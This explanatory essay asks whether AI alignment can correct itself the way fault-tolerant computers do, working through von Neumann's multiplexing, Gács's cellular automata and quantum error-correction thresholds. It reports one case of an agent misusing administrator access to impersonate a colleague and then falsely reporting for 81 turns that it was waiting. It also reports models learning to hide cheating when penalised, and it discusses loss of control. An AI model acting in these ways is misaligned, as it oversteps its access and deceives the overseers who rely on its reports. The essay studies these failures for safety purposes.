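# Fault-tolerance threshold theorems as a model for self-correcting AI alignment

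## What does it mean to say that alignment need not be perfect?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, distinguishes alignment from competence and morality. An aligned system could try to follow its orders and be too stupid to succeed, and a system that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, explains alignment as following what people intend, which can differ from the literal wording of their instructions.

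Nobody has fully achieved alignment. Singh reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no laboratory has solved it well enough. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, says there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding that no combination of current methods eliminates even everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code. So it matters a good deal whether alignment has to be perfect.

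Computer science has a precedent for building reliable systems from imperfect parts. A threshold theorem is a proof that, if each component's fault rate is below a fixed level, redundancy can make a whole computation as reliable as desired. Redundancy here means using several components or checks where one would be enough if it never failed. nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025), an entry in an online reference work, traces an early version for ordinary computers to John von Neumann in 1956; later theorems cover quantum computers. Some AI researchers hope that alignment can work similarly, so that a system need only start close enough to what people intend, because errors will then be corrected faster than new ones appear.

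An overseer is the person or group whose intentions an AI system should serve and who may correct it. An alignment error occurs when the system's goals or conduct depart from what its overseers intend. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from a simulated software company, where an agent (an AI system that acts through tools over many steps) had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing in the run corrected the error. It is debatable whether the agent was misaligned or just confused, but this counts as an alignment error because the definition covers conduct as well as goals.

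Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers. Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them. For now, it ranks this above even ethics, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Corrigibility is therefore partly a safeguard against imperfect alignment. A corrigible system may still object to an order, so long as it does not work against the people entitled to stop it.

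The last term, "successor", means an AI system that an earlier AI system helped to design or train. Transformer reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim their leading models have already contributed to their own development. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a chance of about 60% that a leading model will be able to train its successor without human help by the end of 2028.

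### When nothing corrects the errors

Suppose that a process has n steps, that each step fails independently with probability e, and that the process succeeds only if every step does. The probability of success is then (1 − e)^n. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound on this probability. Because the logarithm of 1 − e is never greater than −e, the probability is at most exp(−en). The bound depends only on en, the expected number of errors, and once en reaches one, the chance of success is at most 37%.

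| Failure probability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A long process can fail often even if each step works 999 times in 1,000. A chain of 100 such steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a chain of 1,000 about 37%, and a chain of 10,000 about once in 20,000 attempts.

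The same table also supports a more optimistic reading, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 69 steps; at 99.9%, this happens at 693. But the chance still falls as the run gets longer. A 99% chance of 10,000 faultless steps requires a failure probability of about one in a million per step, and keeping that chance over a longer run requires an even lower one.

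The steps can be actions in one long task. They can also be members of a group, such as 1,000 copies of a model working in parallel, where a single bad copy could do the damage. Or they can be generations of successors, the case that worries Clark. In his example, an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate becomes 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500 (correctly rounded, 60.6%). His calculation assumes that once a generation is misaligned, all later ones are too.

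The assumption that errors are independent is the most open to attack. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 software tasks and compared the results with the product of the success rates on single tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of the word fragments a language model produces depend on distant context, so the exponent on the success rate per fragment should be closer to the number of these decisive fragments than to the length of the output.

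Dependence can also make matters worse. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, eventually got its code edits right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that drop. The formula is therefore best treated as a baseline, since real chains can do better or worse than it predicts. These experiments also measure whether systems finish tasks, which is largely a matter of competence, so they do not yield an error rate for alignment.

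### Correction that outruns error

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much survival improves when something finds and removes errors. A run is clean, contaminated (it carries an error that has not yet done lasting harm), or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b. They set q at 3% and b at 5%. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With r at 25%, about six in ten do, although q is unchanged. The figures are illustrative, but long-run survival in this model does depend mainly on the recovery rate.

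The hope for alignment is similarly that an imperfect start can suffice if overseers, or AI systems working for them, remove alignment errors faster than new ones arise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes two researchers who think along these lines. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety, holds that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn. He argues that new models need so much capital, and progress has been so smooth, that no single model will gain a decisive advantage. His conclusion depends heavily on these reasons, because overseers can learn from a failure only if they can still try again afterward.

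The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers trace a crash to metal fatigue, mandate inspections, build in redundancy and move on to the next problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies with a fable. Slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. After a while he does neither. Encouraged, they plan to copy him a million times and give the copies superhuman strength. But the beatings have changed only his behaviour, not his wishes, so the demons can infer very little from his good record about what the copies will do. Aviation engineers do not face this problem, because an aeroplane does not learn what inspectors look for. The objection is strongest where overseers correct only the conduct they can see, and weaker if they can also examine a system's goals.

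### Two meanings of "threshold"

How much we can hope for depends on the kind of threshold. A threshold in the weak sense is the point at which correction just keeps pace with new errors, so that total error stays bounded. For example, a boat that takes in 10 litres of water a minute stays afloat if its pump can move 12, but if the leak grows to 13, the boat eventually sinks. Bounded error can still be large. In the model of Wang and colleagues, if b is zero, so that no error is permanent, the chance of finding a run contaminated settles at q/(q + r), or about 11%.

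Suppose a caller has to give a yes-or-no answer over a bad telephone line, and the listener mishears one time in ten, independently each time. If the caller says the answer three times and the listener goes by the majority, the risk of error falls to 2.8%. Saying it five times lowers the risk to 0.9%, and saying it 23 times lowers it to below one in a million. Every two further repetitions cut the risk by roughly two-thirds, so even very high reliability takes little extra time. But if the line is so bad that the listener mishears six times in ten, repetition makes errors more likely, and the majority is wrong 65% of the time when the answer is said three times and 68% when it is said five times.

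In this example, a mishearing rate of one half is a threshold in the strong sense: below it, added redundancy makes failure arbitrarily rare with modest overhead, meaning extra components, time or computation. Threshold theorems prove that such thresholds exist under harder conditions than a telephone call, because in a computer the parts that do the checking can also fail.

Repetition cannot, however, correct a caller who misread the message before calling. If that happens one time in a thousand, the listener will hear the wrong answer all 23 times in those cases, and the risk will never drop below about 0.1%. This is an error floor, a failure rate that more redundancy of the same kind cannot reduce. A process with a high error floor may keep its errors bounded and still fall well short of the strong sense.

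Writers on alignment discuss basins more often than thresholds. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process moves toward the same end state. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility has such a basin, so a system that starts out corrigible enough would help its overseers make it more corrigible. The idea of a basin describes the direction in which a system moves, but not how fast errors disappear or how rare they finally become, so it leaves open which sense of "threshold" applies, if either does.

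### Safety for one generation and for all later ones

A correction process may have to work a thousand times rather than once, and Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* helps to separate these two demands. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid "loss of control". Loss of control means that AI systems take power their users and designers never intended them to have, and take so much of it that they become the dominant actors on the planet. People who never build such agents have avoided the problem rather than solved it. People who build them but can use them safely only for narrow tasks or in tight confinement have handled it.

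Carlsmith's definition deliberately does not require "safety at all scales", the ability to scale safely to the most powerful systems possible, or "permanent safety", a lasting guarantee against loss of control. It does not even require safety for the first few decades. Someone could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while a rogue system built by somebody else is already out of control.

Carlsmith also does not require "complete alignment", in which AI systems fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. The traditional argument for requiring it is that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals without limit and nobody will be able to correct it or shut it down, so any mistake in the goals will grow until it ruins the future. Carlsmith does not take these premises for granted. He thinks that limits on a system's options, and motives such as an aversion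 to lying, can probably contribute to safety, and that people should not give up on being able to correct the system. If they can still correct it, there is much less reason to demand perfect goals.

That makes room for one generation of imperfect but safe systems. The hope about self-correction is more ambitious because it concerns all the generations after it. Carlsmith connects the two by suggesting that safe superintelligent systems could design the next generation and ensure its safety, or report that they cannot. For this, he writes, they must already be in a "basin of corrigibility", with motives that lead them to maintain the same properties in future systems. Those motives are a reason to expect successors to stay safe, but Clark's arithmetic also requires the rate at which generations fail to pass on their good qualities. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low by ordinary standards,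 yet without repair it gives the line about a 39% chance of having gone wrong by generation 500.

### What the comparison has to establish

The comparison with threshold theorems is only a figure of speech unless its supporters can define an error. This is easy in a computer, where a bit is wrong if it is 0 when it should be 1. An overseer's intentions can be much less clear. Carlsmith imagines a developer whose written rules imply that a model should lie about its safety-relevant properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The developer never considered this case, so if the model lies, it is hard to say whether it has erred. Carlsmith replies that flagrant cases are clear enough, since no developer would hesitate to reject rules that implied killing everyone. That is persuasive for catastrophes, but a process that must catch small errors before they grow also has to recognise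 them.

There must also be a way to detect the error, and having evidence of it available is not enough. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

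Once an error is detected, a correction step has to remove it. In the same sample, a deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, and no response removed it. A correction can also make the next error harder to find. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The number of known errors then falls even though the models are still cheating.

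The last requirement is a fault rate below the threshold. Checking this requires knowing how often new alignment errors arise per action, per system or per generation, and how often they can arise, in the same units, before errors accumulate faster than they are corrected. The second number has to allow for mistakes made by whatever does the correcting. In the telephone example the threshold was one half, but that calculation assumed that mishearings were independent and that the listener counted without error. Until someone does an equivalent calculation for AI systems, we cannot tell whether an alignment error rate of one in a thousand is low enough.

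## How can a reliable computer be built from unreliable parts?

The listener in the telephone example sometimes misheard but always counted correctly. A computer has no such perfect counter, because the circuits that compare copies are no more reliable than the circuits that produce them. John von Neumann addressed this harder problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published in 1956.

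Von Neumann imagined a machine made of gates, simple components that take in a few signals, each either 0 or 1, and put out one such signal. Each time a gate operates, it puts out the wrong signal with the same probability e, regardless of what happens elsewhere in the machine. We can take e to be less than one half, since a gate that is usually wrong can be treated as a gate for the opposite function.

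### How noise erases a signal

A very simple machine of this kind is a memory that holds one bit by feeding a gate's output back into its input. Suppose the bit is right with probability r and the gate fails with probability e. One step later, the bit is right if it was right before and the gate worked, or if it was wrong before and the gate failed, so the new probability is (1 − e)r + e(1 − r). Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2e)(r − 1/2), so the memory's margin over a coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2e at every step. With e at 1%, a bit that starts out right is still right about 57% of the time after 100 steps and 50.002% of the time after 500.

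Two errors can cancel in this memory, whereas a single failure in Clark's line of successors is permanent. But cancellation does not make the memory reliable. Von Neumann remarked that a wrong answer from the machine is less of a danger than an irrelevant one, which no longer depends on the input.

Every noisy gate loses some information about earlier signals, whatever its function. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a bound on how much survives. If a gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 with the same probability e, the surviving fraction is at most (1 − 2e)², or about 96% when e is 1%. A long chain of gates therefore loses nearly all the information. A circuit can make up for this loss only by sending the signal along many paths at once and recombining them.

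### A vote counted by a faulty gate

One way to combine unreliable parts is to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its inputs share. If each input is wrong with probability h, independently of the others, then exactly two are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h) and all three with probability h³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability M = 3h² − 2h³.

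The gate's output is wrong in two cases. Either the majority is wrong and the gate works, which has probability (1 − e)M, or the majority is right and the gate fails, which has probability e(1 − M). Adding the two gives

new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

This output can serve as one of the inputs to a further vote, and so on, so we need to know where repeated use of the formula leads. An error rate that the formula leaves unchanged is a fixed point. One of these is h = 1/2, which is pure noise. Dividing out the factor h − 1/2 leaves the quadratic equation (1 − 2e)h² − (1 − 2e)h + e = 0, whose solutions are

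h = 1/2 ± (1/2)√((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)).

The solution with the minus sign is the useful one, an error rate below one half at which the machine can settle. (The one with the plus sign is its mirror image, a machine that has settled on the wrong answer.) The expression under the root is positive only if e is below 1/6, so above that rate no useful fixed point exists. Here is what happens to inputs that start out wrong 20% of the time:

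| Gate failure rate e | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.03% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 50% |

When gates rarely fail, a few votes bring the error down almost to the failure rate of a single gate. When gates fail 10% of the time, the votes still help, but the error settles well above 10%. When they fail 20% of the time, the votes do harm, and even perfect inputs would decay into noise.

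When the inputs are only slightly better than a coin toss, a faultless majority vote multiplies their margin over one half by 3/2. The gate's own noise then multiplies that margin by 1 − 2e. The margin grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which gives the limit of e < 1/6.

So far this is a threshold only in the weak sense. The error can never fall below e, because the answer comes from a final gate that fails with probability e however good its inputs are.

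Computing is also harder than storing information. The formula applies to three inputs that should agree, but the inputs to a computing gate may correctly differ, and then one wrong input can make the output wrong. The gate's error can be as high as e + 3h. Von Neumann therefore alternated computation with voting, so that each round of voting repairs errors from the computation before it. His proof that this works holds only for e below 0.73%. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) accordingly distinguishes a denoising threshold, for cleaning up a signal, from a computation threshold.

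The scheme also needed far too many gates to be practical. Each further level of computation tripled the number of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have multiplied it by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, a factor von Neumann estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Signals carried on bundles

His second construction, multiplexing, avoids both the last gate and the tripling. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

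Von Neumann worked this out for what are now called NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any logical function. Each step of the original computation becomes two stages. In the executive stage, N gates perform the step, each taking one wire from each of the two input bundles. In the restoring stage, the machine duplicates the resulting bundle, shuffles the wires and passes them in pairs through another N gates. It does this twice because one pass inverts the signals.

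Suppose e is 0.5% and two bundles should both carry a 1, but 5% of the wires in each are wrong. The correct output is a 0. On average, von Neumann's formulas give about 10.2% wrong wires after the executive stage, because a wrong wire from either bundle is enough to spoil a gate's output. The restoring stage then reduces this to about 3.5%, below the initial 5%, and the bundle is ready for the next step.

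No single gate now determines the answer. A malfunction requires more than 7% of the wires in a bundle to be wrong at once, which becomes less likely as the number of wires grows. This works as long as e is below 1.07%. Above that, the risk of malfunction stays higher than some fixed level, however many wires each bundle has.

For e = 0.5%, von Neumann estimated how the risk falls as the bundle grows. The editor of a 2010 edition found an error in one of the printed formulas and recalculated the figures from another formula.

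| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction, von Neumann's figure | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

In the upper range, roughly every 1,150 additional wires cut the risk by a factor of ten without any improvement in the gates, so this is a threshold in the strong sense.

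Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that should make only one error in eight hours. That is one malfunction in about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, and achieving it would take bundles of 14,000 wires. Enlarging the bundles by a quarter, to 17,500 wires, would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable. Since bundles of N wires turn every original gate into 3N gates, he considered the method impractical for the technology of his day, though not necessarily for something as finely built as a nervous system.

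The answer has to stay on the bundle until something more reliable than a gate can read it. If a single unreliable gate converted the bundle back to one wire, the failure rate would return to e.

### How much noise, and at what price

The limits of 0.73% and 1.07% apply to von Neumann's particular designs, and a better design might tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, recount that Hajek and Weller found the exact threshold for formulas built from three-input gates in 1991, almost four decades after von Neumann's work. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one place. Such formulas can reliably compute every logical function if the gates' error rate is below one sixth, but no design can achieve this at or above that rate.

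Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs, where the threshold is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × B),

and B is the number of ways to choose half of k − 1 objects. For three inputs this gives 1/6 again. For five it gives about 23.3% and for seven about 27.1%, and as k grows the threshold approaches one half. The negative half of their proof concerns memory. To compute a function of many variables, a formula has to carry some input through many layers of gates. They show that no k-input gate can hold back the decay of that input better than a majority gate does, so if repeated majority votes lose the bit, every other design loses it too.

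Two-input gates tolerate less noise. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the exact threshold for formulas is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study from the makers of the verification program PRISM, compares this with von Neumann's first estimate of 1.07%, which was too low by a factor of about eight.

For general circuits, where a gate's output may go to several places, an earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation once e reaches 1/2 − 1/(2√k), which is about 21.1% for three-input gates. These results leave open whether a circuit could compute reliably when e is between 16.7% and 21.1%, where every formula fails.

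In these theorems, a reliable computer only has to give the right output more than half the time, by some fixed margin, for every input. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains that this is enough because repeating the whole computation and taking the majority of the outputs cuts the error exponentially, as in the telephone example, provided that the majority is computed correctly.

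Longer computations need more redundancy. A computation with n gates fails with probability at most d if each step fails with probability at most d/n. If the computation is a thousand times as long, each step must therefore fail a thousandth as often, which requires about 3,500 extra wires per bundle in von Neumann's table. Bundle size thus grows with the logarithm of n, and the whole machine needs on the order of n log n gates.

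For some functions, no construction can do better. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, cite lower bounds of the form s log s for functions whose result can depend on s separate inputs at once. They also studied whether codes more efficient than repetition could reduce the overhead to a constant factor when the inputs are already encoded. They found that no family of the codes they considered can combine constant redundancy, protection against a growing number of errors, and quick operations on chosen pairs of encoded bits.

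Noise also slows computation. The bound that Sun presents implies that when three-input gates fail 10% of the time, the minimum depth of a large circuit rises by about 68%.

### Correction without a protected controller

Von Neumann assumed that gates could fail but that the wiring was perfect. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, saw this as a serious gap, because the wiring needed for error correction is intricate and, in three-dimensional space, requires longer wires as the machine grows, which are more likely to fail. He wanted a machine in which the structure that corrects errors was exposed to the same errors as everything else.

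His solution is a cellular automaton, a row of identical cells that all update their states at the same time. One fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. At every step, each cell has a small probability p of breaking the rule. Because the cells are identical, none is built specially to check the others. The organisation that corrects errors exists only as software, in the pattern of the cells' states, so errors can damage it too.

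Simple voting fails here. Suppose every cell should hold a 0, and each takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. A lone 1 disappears at once, but two adjacent 1s give each other a majority and stay. Gács expected such islands to destroy the memory after about 1/p² steps, although nobody had fully proved it.

A lopsided vote works in two dimensions. Under Andrei Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. A cell at the northeastern corner of an island of errors has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it reverts to the correct value, and the island erodes from that corner however large it is. A single row has no corners where this erosion can start. Boris Tsirelson built a reliable one-dimensional memory in the 1970s, but it used three kinds of component and relied on an error-proof master plan to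 change their arrangement.

Gács, building on ideas of Georgii Kurdyumov, used self-simulation to eliminate the master plan. The cells form blocks, and each block simulates a single cell of the same automaton. These blocks form larger blocks that do the same, for as many levels as the computation needs. Within a block, the rule repairs a few scattered errors. A burst that wrecks a whole block amounts to one faulty cell at the next level, where the neighbouring blocks repair it in the same way. Higher levels repair larger bursts, which are much rarer.

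The proof is famously difficult. One reason, according to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), is that a long run of errors can by chance resemble a valid piece of the block structure that does the correcting.

Gács obtained a threshold in the strong sense. For p below a fixed bound, a large enough hierarchy makes the chance of a wrong result arbitrarily small, while the number of cells and the running time each grow only by a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Redundancy must still grow with the task, because no fixed number of cells can hold even one bit for longer than a time exponential in that number.

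His first version needed the complete hierarchy in place at the start. He later found a self-organising version, according to *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026), which traces the history of these automata.

The proven thresholds are tiny, and proving that a threshold exists evidently does not establish where it lies. Gács and Reif (1988), in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array*, greatly simplified the construction by replacing each cell of a one-dimensional computer with a plane of copies that apply a rule of Toom's. Their proof covers only fault rates below 10⁻²⁸, a bound they called ridiculously small. A colleague soon raised it to 10⁻⁷. Simulations by Charles Bennett, however, indicated that Toom's rule can preserve a bit at fault rates of up to about 5%.

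More noise does not always mean less memory. *Undecidable quantum storage* mentions a one-dimensional automaton by Marsan, Sablik and Törmä that switches twice, as the noise increases, between forgetting its starting state and retaining some trace of it, so a system of this kind has no single noise threshold.

### What the theorems take for granted

All these constructions require a known correct output. Von Neumann took the machine's intended function as given, and his bundles protect against execution errors, which are failures to carry out that function. They do not protect against specification errors, which are mistakes in the intended function, just as repetition could not help the caller who had misread the message. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) finds a related limit in networks of idealised neurons. Extra copies of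 each unit let the network correct a random flip by majority vote, but they do not increase its tolerance to systematic errors. Knowing the correct output may be the hardest condition to meet in alignment, where even defining an error is difficult.

Faults must also be independent, or nearly so. Gács needed a slightly weaker condition, that for any chosen set of m places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most p to the power m. This allows some dependence, but many faults occurring together must still be very unlikely. If a single event disabled every wire of a 10,000-wire bundle once in a million operations, the bundle would malfunction at least that often, whereas von Neumann's table gives fewer than two malfunctions in ten billion operations. AI systems that share their training could well violate the condition.

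Von Neumann's shuffling of the wires serves the same purpose. He warned that without shuffling, a machine can preserve its errors if signals return to the gates they came from.

A further condition is a constant fault rate. Von Neumann admitted that this was unrealistic, since a gate may fail more often with some inputs or as it ages, and no two gates are quite alike. For Gács's theorem, an upper bound on the rate is enough, but it must hold for every component, at every moment and at every size of machine. In Gács's later *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, the parts need not become more reliable as the machine grows, as long as they don't become less reliable. If more capable AI systems made alignment errors more often, their error rate could exceed a threshold that earlier systems had stayed below.

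Correction has to happen in parallel, because stored information decays everywhere at once. If a single repairer visits the bits of a 100-bit memory one after another, each bit goes 100 steps between repairs. At a fault rate of 1% per step, a bit then has only about a 57% chance of being correct when the repairer returns. In a larger memory, the wait is longer. The amount of correcting machinery must therefore grow with the size of the system it corrects.

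Finally, the theorems assume a constant supply of working parts. In the automata of Gács and of Gács and Reif, a fault can change a cell's state but not its rule, so the cell follows the rule again at the next step unless another fault occurs. Both papers acknowledge that permanent failures may matter more in practice and that researchers had not studied them in the same generality. Permanent failures matter because they accumulate. If one in a thousand of the working gates in a multiplexed machine went permanently wrong each day and nobody replaced them, the share of bad gates would pass von Neumann's limit of 1.07% on the eleventh day.

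## What did the quantum threshold theorem prove, and under what assumptions?

Von Neumann's machines copy each signal onto many wires and repair it by comparing the copies. A quantum computer cannot do this directly, and for some years it was unclear whether quantum information could be protected at all. The quantum threshold theorem removed that doubt. It is useful for thinking about alignment because its later versions specify how much correlation, and even adversarial behavior, a machine can tolerate among its faults.

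A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, has a state that is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and afterwards only the measured value remains. A quantum computation has to keep such combinations intact until the end, even though the surroundings constantly disturb them.

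Knill, Laflamme and Zurek explain in *Resilient Quantum Computation* why majority voting does not carry over to qubits. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so there are no copies to compare. Taking a vote also seems to require measuring the qubits, which would destroy their superposition. And a qubit's amplitudes can drift by any amount, whereas an ordinary bit can only flip. Some physicists concluded that nobody would ever be able to use the theoretical power of quantum computers. Then, in the mid-1990s, Peter Shor and Andrew Steane found codes that overcome all these obstacles.

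### Finding an error without reading the data

The three-qubit bit-flip code shows the principle, although it protects against only one kind of error. It encodes α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. The three qubits are entangled rather than copies of the original, so the information is in their joint state and not in any single qubit.

The computer looks for errors by measuring whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree. It uses helper qubits for this, so it never measures the value of any single data qubit. The two results are called the syndrome.

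| Flipped qubit | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | none |
| 1 | differ | agree | flip qubit 1 |
| 2 | differ | differ | flip qubit 2 |
| 3 | agree | differ | flip qubit 3 |

If noise flips qubit 1, the state becomes α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. In both terms, the first two qubits differ and the last two agree. The syndrome is therefore the same whatever α and β are, so measuring it reveals nothing about them and leaves the state undisturbed. Flipping qubit 1 back restores the original state.

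The same measurement also handles continuous errors. Suppose noise flips qubit 1 only slightly, giving the flipped state an amplitude of 0.1. With probability 99%, measuring the syndrome shows no error and removes the small drift. With probability 1%, it shows a flip of qubit 1, and the flip is now complete, so the usual repair works. Knill and colleagues point out that every error on a qubit is a combination of a few standard ones, so a code that corrects the standard errors corrects all the others too.

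The code fails if two qubits flip. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, for example, the syndrome is the same as for a flip of qubit 3 alone, so the correction flips qubit 3 as well and turns the state into α|111⟩ + β|000⟩. When each qubit flips independently with probability p, the probability that at least two flip is 3p² − 2p³, which is von Neumann's formula for a wrong majority.

A qubit can also suffer a phase flip, which changes α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The three-qubit code cannot detect this error. Aharonov and Ben-Or explain in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* that a suitable mathematical transformation turns a phase flip into a bit flip, so a larger code can check for both kinds of flip. Steane's code uses seven qubits and six checks. The checks have 64 possible results, exactly enough to distinguish every combination of the eight possibilities for bit flips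 (none, or one on any of the seven qubits) and the same eight for phase flips.

Quantum engineers can therefore correct an error without knowing the protected data, as long as they know some relation that holds in every undamaged state, such as the agreement of the three qubits. This makes the condition of a known correct output less demanding for alignment. Overseers who could not say exactly what a system should do might still notice an error if they knew a relation that every acceptable state satisfies. However, they would have to find that relation in a system whose internal workings come from training, whereas quantum engineers create theirs when they encode the data.

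### From one level of protection to many

The checks themselves use faulty gates, so Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill's *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes* distinguishes a fault (an operation that goes wrong) from an error (a damaged qubit). One fault can cause many errors if later gates spread the damage.

To keep a single fault from causing several errors in a block, designers replace each gate of the original computation with a "gadget", a small circuit that performs the same operation on encoded qubits and then corrects errors. Where possible, the gadget's gates connect only qubits that hold the same position in different blocks, so a fault cannot spread within a block. The computer tests its helper qubits before using them and measures the syndrome more than once. With these precautions, a single fault leaves at most one error in each block, which the next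 correction removes. The gadget fails only if at least two faults occur close together.

If each operation fails independently with probability p, the gadget fails with probability at most Cp². C is at most the number of pairs of places where faults can occur in the gadget and the correction steps just before it, and it is smaller if many of those pairs are harmless. Encoding helps if Cp² < p, which means p must be below p_th = 1/C.

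One level of this may not be enough for a long computation. Shor's first fault-tolerant scheme, in 1996, used larger codes for longer computations, but it also required gates whose error rate shrank as the computation grew. The way to make do with a fixed error rate is concatenation, which treats each encoded qubit as if it were a plain one and encodes it again with the same code. Since the gadgets at the second level consist of gadgets that fail with probability Cp², they fail with probability at most C(Cp²)² = C³p⁴. Each further level squares the ratio of the failure rate to the threshold, so after k levels

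failure rate = p_th × (p/p_th)^(2^k).

Here is what the formula gives for a threshold of 1%, which corresponds to C = 100:

| Fault rate p | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.004% |
| 0.9% | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 16% | above 100% |

Starting from 0.1%, three levels of encoding make failure ten million times rarer. Starting from 0.9%, they cut the failure rate only by about half, so being barely below the threshold helps little in practice. Starting from 2%, the formula gives a higher failure rate at each level, until the figure exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The formula is an upper limit on failure, so it shows that encoding works below 1/C but not whether it also works somewhat above. But every code has some rate above which encoding becomes self-defeating, as the introductory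 guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains.

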